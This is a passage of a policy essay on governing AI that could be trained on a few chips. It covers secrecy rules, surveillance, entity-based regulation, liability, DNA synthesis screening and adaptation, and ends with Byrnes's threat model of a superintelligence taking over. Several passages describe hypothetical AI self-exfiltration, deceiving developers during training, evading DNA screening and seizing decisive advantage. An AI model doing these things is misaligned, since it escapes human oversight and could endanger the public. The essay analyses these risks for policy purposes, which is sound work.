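Nuclear physics is the more encouraging precedent for controlling ideas. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Scher cites this "born secret" rule as a model for protecting AI algorithms. He also mentions the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government keep patent applications secret if publishing them could harm national security.

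Scientists began with voluntary restraint in 1940, when American physicists agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission that might help Germany build a bomb. The agreement worked fairly well among a small group of people who knew each other and feared the same enemy. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

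The one major court test of the born-secret rule ended without a final decision. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, compiled from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked it, which shows that American courts will sometimes restrain publication when they fear a catastrophe. But within months other people worked out and published similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article.

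The main barrier to building a nuclear bomb has always been getting the material, not secrecy about the design. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in less than three years. But countries that want nuclear weapons still have to make or steal highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large facilities that inspectors and satellites can find.

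Governments can monitor large AI data centres used for language models, much as they monitor enriched uranium. In the small-compute scenario, AI has no equivalent physical input, so governments would have to rely almost entirely on keeping research secret. That would be hard because people use the same mathematics and software to translate text, recommend films and read medical scans.

### Preventive surveillance

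The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme version of this problem in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make at home from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use them, and normal policing couldn't prevent every attack. Bostrom hypothesizes that some future technology may put the world in this position by default.

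General AI on ten chips could be such a technology, if a single badly designed or malicious system could cause a catastrophe and others couldn't contain it. The possible remedies Bostrom discusses include restricting the technology's development, preventing harmful acts through extremely effective policing, and much closer global cooperation between governments. To illustrate such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with software watching for signs of danger and officials investigating any alarm. He presents this as a thought experiment, and warns that building even part of such a system could make tyranny easier.

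Surveillance would probably be less effective against an undiscovered algorithm than against the home-made bombs Bostrom imagines, because the police would know what a bomb looked like. A camera pointed at a programmer's screen would show lines of code, and monitoring software would have to distinguish a harmless student project from the start of something dangerous, even when the learning method was unfamiliar. A government with software that could do this reliably would be close to having the algorithm itself.

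Such a system would also do harm every day, whether or not it prevented a catastrophe. People might avoid controversial subjects because they knew officials could be reading their notes. Scher warns that governments could misuse research monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate science, and that inspectors could leak valuable secrets. Badly drafted rules could do great damage even if officials meant well. Scher considers whistleblower programmes fairly safe in this respect, but says other methods would need extremely careful safeguards.

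Restricting the research would also prevent useful work. A better learning algorithm might help design medicines or make robots practical, and researchers who want to make brain-like AI safe have to study how it could work. If a restriction stopped them while a hidden group continued, the world would be less prepared for that group's system.

These drawbacks matter less to someone who thinks the alternative is human extinction. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule, but consider both preferable to the present course. That argument is strongest for measures that would probably work. Intrusive surveillance to find a few people with ten chips would have most of the same drawbacks and be much less certain to work.

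### When AI systems do the research

Every plan to monitor researchers assumes that people do the research, but Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any international agreement takes effect.

A secret AI project currently needs both chips and people with rare skills, so governments can look for either. If AI systems could do the research, the project would need only chips. No researcher would have to move abroad, break a promise to an inspector or hide the work from family. A copied AI model leaves fewer traces than a human researcher, especially if it can run on consumer hardware.

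Monitoring would be easier to accept if AI systems did the research, however. Scher points out that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. Cloud companies already scan their models' inputs and outputs for signs of misuse, and could also scan for forbidden AI research. But users may disguise their requests, and the scanning works only on monitored chips. Scher thinks governments would need to cover virtually every relevant cluster to be confident.

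He also suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research. An agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. This would make AI much less useful to programmers, who are among its main users. The tests would also share the weaknesses of other capability tests, and someone could later train the model further.

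Open-weight models would be the hardest to control. The parameters of the largest ones take up about 1,000 gigabytes, according to Barnett. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's treaty would let people keep unregistered, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. If a developer published a model of that size that could do AI research, people could legally own enough unregistered hardware to run it, and could use the model to look for the new algorithm.

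## Which protections do not depend on seeing the training run?

Even if a government never finds the ten chips, it can set rules for AI companies, punish harmful uses and control some of the things an attacker would need to buy. These measures don't require knowing how anyone trained the system, but they take effect at different times, and several would not affect the small team at all.

### Regulation by company

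*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as organisations instead of regulating particular models or uses. In its sample wording, the rules apply to any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The paper leaves open what the rules would require, which could range from regular disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants receive.

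American law already supervises many financial companies themselves, not just their products, because the products change quickly and a failure inside the company can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug normally stays the same once it leaves the factory. A system that learns every day keeps changing, so it is more like a bank's products than a drug.

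Compute thresholds were already missing capable models before this proposal. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 1e26 FLOP in California's SB 1047. A spending test avoids this problem as long as a large company finds the new method. If one of the largest developers finds it in a ten-chip experiment, the rules apply to that experiment from the first day because the developer's spending on language models already exceeds $1 billion.

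Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether learning after release counts as training, which they say is one of the questions that make training compute hard to define. They also ask whether a threshold should apply to a small model if a larger, regulated model invented its architecture. With a spending test, neither answer changes which companies the rules cover. A covered company might have to report regularly on new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between.

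Rules for a company can also cover how well it guards its algorithms. This would be especially useful in the small-compute scenario, because anyone who stole the algorithm would need only ten chips to use it.

None of this would apply to the small team, because its spending would be far below the $1 billion trigger. That sum would pay for about 24,000 to 36,000 reference runs. A team that spent $40,000 on computing and $1 million on salaries would reach roughly a thousandth of the trigger, and the $20 million that Carmack's Keen Technologies announced in 2022 is only 2% of it. Lowering the trigger to $1 million would bring in a great many ordinary start-ups and remove one of the proposal's main advantages, that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

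Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this weakness. They think special rules for the largest companies would still be necessary if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without intensive international coordination. But they think the spread of these abilities would justify massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

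According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a related plan to create a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. An unknown five-person team would not be a member of the organisation.

### Duties triggered by capability or use

Lawmakers could instead base duties on what a system can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal standards body define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks. A general AI trained on ten chips could meet that definition as easily as one trained on 100,000.

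As with designation in the EU, such a duty would come only after the system had become capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and that researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous. Developers would also have a reason not to test for them, since a worrying result would bring new obligations. Outside evaluators can reduce that problem at a large company, but nobody outside the small team would know there was anything to test. And if Byrnes is right that one training run could take a system from unimpressive to superhuman, the duty would begin too late to influence the run.

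Rules on how AI is used would apply more reliably to the team's customers than to the team. Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar services. A bank that used the team's learner to decide on loans would have had to assess it, however little compute the learner's training took. The bill exempted small businesses, so the team would probably have had no duties under it.

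A team that kept its learner to itself would have no customers, so it would not trigger such a rule. Rules on use also don't help much with a system that deceives its own developers during training. Laws against fraud and computer intrusion already apply to the team, but prosecutors normally need a crime and a suspect before they can act.

### Liability, incident reports and whistleblowers

American common law already gives the team a general duty to take reasonable care, whatever its size. But a lawsuit is a stronger threat to someone with money to lose. SB 1047 defined "critical harms" as mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million. A team with $1 million could pay at most 0.2% of a $500 million claim, so the rest gives it no financial reason to be careful. The victims would also have to prove that the team's system caused the damage. Compulsory insurance would make more money available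 for claims and give an insurer a reason to ask questions, but officials would first have to know that the team needed a policy.

Some liability proposals assume that a developer sells something. *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises a plan by Dean Ball in which private organisations, licensed by the federal government, would set safety standards. The plan mainly concerns a developer's liability when customers misuse its models. A team with no customers faces no such lawsuits, so it has less reason to follow the standards.

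*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) recommends that governments set up incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. The new state laws require frontier developers to report incidents, so covering the small team would require extending that duty to everyone and providing a form that people could fill in without a compliance department. The team would also have to recognise an incident. If its learner copied itself to an outside computer, the team might not notice, or might treat the copying as an embarrassing bug.

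Outsiders could report harm without knowing what caused it. A hospital might report an unusual intrusion while a bank reported strange transfers, and a shared database could help investigators connect the two. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's role in harm is often indirect and hard to trace. These reports would come after the first damage, but possibly before the worst.

A whistleblower could act earlier than anyone else, even before training began. But California's protections are part of a law on frontier developers, and a small team might consist of founders, students and contractors. To cover them, a law would have to protect people without an employment contract and give them an agency to report to that could understand the warning. Rewards would also need a different design, because the securities regulator pays informants a share of the penalties, which might be very little if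 the team had almost no money. A fixed reward from public funds would solve that problem, but a small team would still have few insiders who could come forward.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some protections, such as screening DNA orders, work without identifying the developer. Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to the customer's sequence. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The same check applies whether a professor, a language model or an unknown learner designed the sequence.

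The White House made such screening a condition of federal life-science funding in April 2024, according to the US government page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR). A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.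 Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the laboratory, must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. If the reference team were privately funded, it could legally buy from a supplier that screened nobody. Suppliers that also serve customers covered by the policy may choose to screen everyone, but those that serve only private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a provider that skips screening may win the order. He wants Congress to make screening mandatory.

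Two bills in Congress would make gene synthesis screening mandatory. S. 3741 would have the Commerce Department require providers to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and then went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the Congress that meets in January 2027. If a national law passes, foreign suppliers might also adopt screening to keep access to the American market, Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

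Even a law that covered every buyer would leave gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, includes several American biosecurity researchers' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter an existing organism's DNA without synthesising it from scratch. AI may also be able to redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles anything in the databases.

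Partial coverage is still worth having. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that include screening by more than 80% of suppliers and a 90% success rate in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each of them catches 90% of dangerous orders. A buyer who places a dangerous order with a random supplier has a 72% chance of triggering an alarm. If the results are independent, a buyer who tries three suppliers has a 63% chance of getting at least one order through, but a 98% chance of triggering at least one alarm.

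That calculation assumes the buyer can't tell which suppliers are careless, and Monrad and colleagues want policies that keep buyers from finding out. A capable AI might identify those suppliers anyway, or persuade an approved laboratory to place the order. Screening is therefore a better defence against a person with a helpful AI model than against a superintelligence looking for any way around it.

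### Software and other targets

Software has no equivalent of the DNA supplier, since an attacker can write malicious code without ordering anything, so the control has to be at the target. System owners can repair flaws, limit access to sensitive systems and watch for intruders, no matter who built the attacking AI. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend preparing for when those defences fail, such as by installing backup power in hospitals and practising how to restart an electricity grid.

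These measures can work against the small team's learner even if no one knows it exists. A few hundred careful DNA suppliers could protect everyone from some biological attacks, but each hospital or power company has to secure its own computers, and many run old equipment that is difficult to update. An AI that finds flaws much faster than people can repair them could keep attacking even a careful owner's computers.

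The table compares several dangers. The election and decision-making examples draw on Bernardi and colleagues, and the last row describes Byrnes's main fear.

| Danger | Who could block it without knowing about the training run | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A virus built from synthetic DNA | DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesizers | Unscreened orders, older machines and other ways of altering organisms |
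| An attack on a hospital or power grid | The owner of the computers under attack | Unknown flaws and systems that nobody maintains |
| Fake videos that mislead voters | Social media companies, in part | Private messages and material that looks genuine |
| Institutions handing important decisions to unreliable AI | Each institution, or the regulator of its industry | Gradual changes that seem sensible one at a time |
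| A superintelligence pursuing its own goals | No single person or organisation | Whichever route the others have left open |

The first two dangers have fairly definite points of control. But persuasion and over-reliance on AI involve millions of ordinary decisions, so no single supplier or owner can prevent them. A law can protect a few especially important decisions. For example, a 2023 American bill proposed to block AI systems from launching nuclear weapons on their own.

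### The case for adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues call these adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the harm from a given AI capability without changing who has it. They distinguish adaptation from controlling which systems developers build or release. They argue that as training costs fall and more people can afford a capability, governments would have to control ever smaller groups, and eventually individual citizens. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing when OpenAI trained it in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Adaptation also leaves people free to use the same systems for good purposes.

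Their framework groups adaptations by when they act. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away secrets. The company can avoid some attacks by making its staff's contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and limiting how many can open sensitive files. It can reduce the damage from a successful theft by keeping some false documents among the real ones. None of these steps depends on which AI wrote the email.

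Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. They warn that AI may change faster than institutions can complete the cycle. Countries took decades to act on smoking after its dangers became widely known. The new DNA policy has been quicker, but it will not be fully enforced until October 2027, 29 months after the executive order of May 2025. On Byrnes's two-year timetable, a government that started a similar process on the day the new algorithm first attracted attention would finish too late.

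AI companies could speed up some of this work. Bernardi and colleagues, like Pilz and colleagues, think leading developers could use their head start to repair software before weaker models can exploit it, and they want governments to encourage this. Companies could also release new models in stages to give hospitals and software companies time to prepare.

This plan is reasonable for a language model that others will match a year later. But the small team's discovery could temporarily leave the large developers with the weaker models. The defences they had already installed would still help, since the new learner couldn't exploit flaws that a language model had found and repaired. However, it might find flaws that the older model had missed.

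### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes expects most plans to use AI for defence to fail, because the new kind of AI would improve too quickly for defenders to make use of its early versions. He also thinks years of experience with weaker general AI would not keep the first superintelligence from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for the power to defeat every competitor. Even if progress came in three or five stages, he expects at least one jump to be large enough for the newest system to overpower everything before it. An AI would itself need a decisive advantage to prevent this by securing every data centre in the world.

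The first part of the objection depends on his estimate that very little work separates the method's first impressive results from superintelligence. If that work took a decade, defenders could study early versions, use them to repair software and learn which protections failed. This part of his argument doesn't require training to use little compute, because a secret project in a giant data centre that reached superintelligence within months would leave the public just as little time.

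The reverse case, in which training takes little compute but progress is slow, is more hopeful. Chip controls and thresholds still fail, but adaptation has time to work. Adaptation would also be more valuable than it is now, because governments would have few other ways to protect people from thousands of small developers.

To gain a decisive advantage, the first system would also need to be far more capable than every AI defending against it, stay ahead until it acted, and quickly turn its intelligence into physical power. A machine might design a weapon or a robot in an afternoon, but someone or something would still have to obtain the materials and build it. One of Byrnes's readers considers these logistics one of the most important points of disagreement about how fast AI could change the world.

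Byrnes thinks the system could get round this obstacle, partly because the world may already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level copies. This part of his argument does rely on small compute, since each copy must need little compute to run. At the rate assumed for the reference run, 100 million copies would need about 5 million H100s for the calculations alone, and the system would first have to gain control of those chips. That would be hard for a learner that starts on ten chips, though less so if it can break into data centres or earn enough money to rent the chips.

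To use such an advantage to harm people, the system would need dangerous goals, either its own or given to it by its owner. Byrnes argues separately that brain-like AI would probably have dangerous goals unless researchers find a much better way to control it. Someone could accept his forecast about speed and still doubt this claim.

His objection is strongest against defences that depend on seeing the new system first, and weaker against measures completed in advance. His own guess of 5 to 25 years before superintelligence leaves time for many of these. Spare vaccine factories, DNA order screening and backup power for hospitals would help against a reckless person with a powerful AI, whenever that AI arrived. They would protect much less against a system that could study every defence and attack the weakest.
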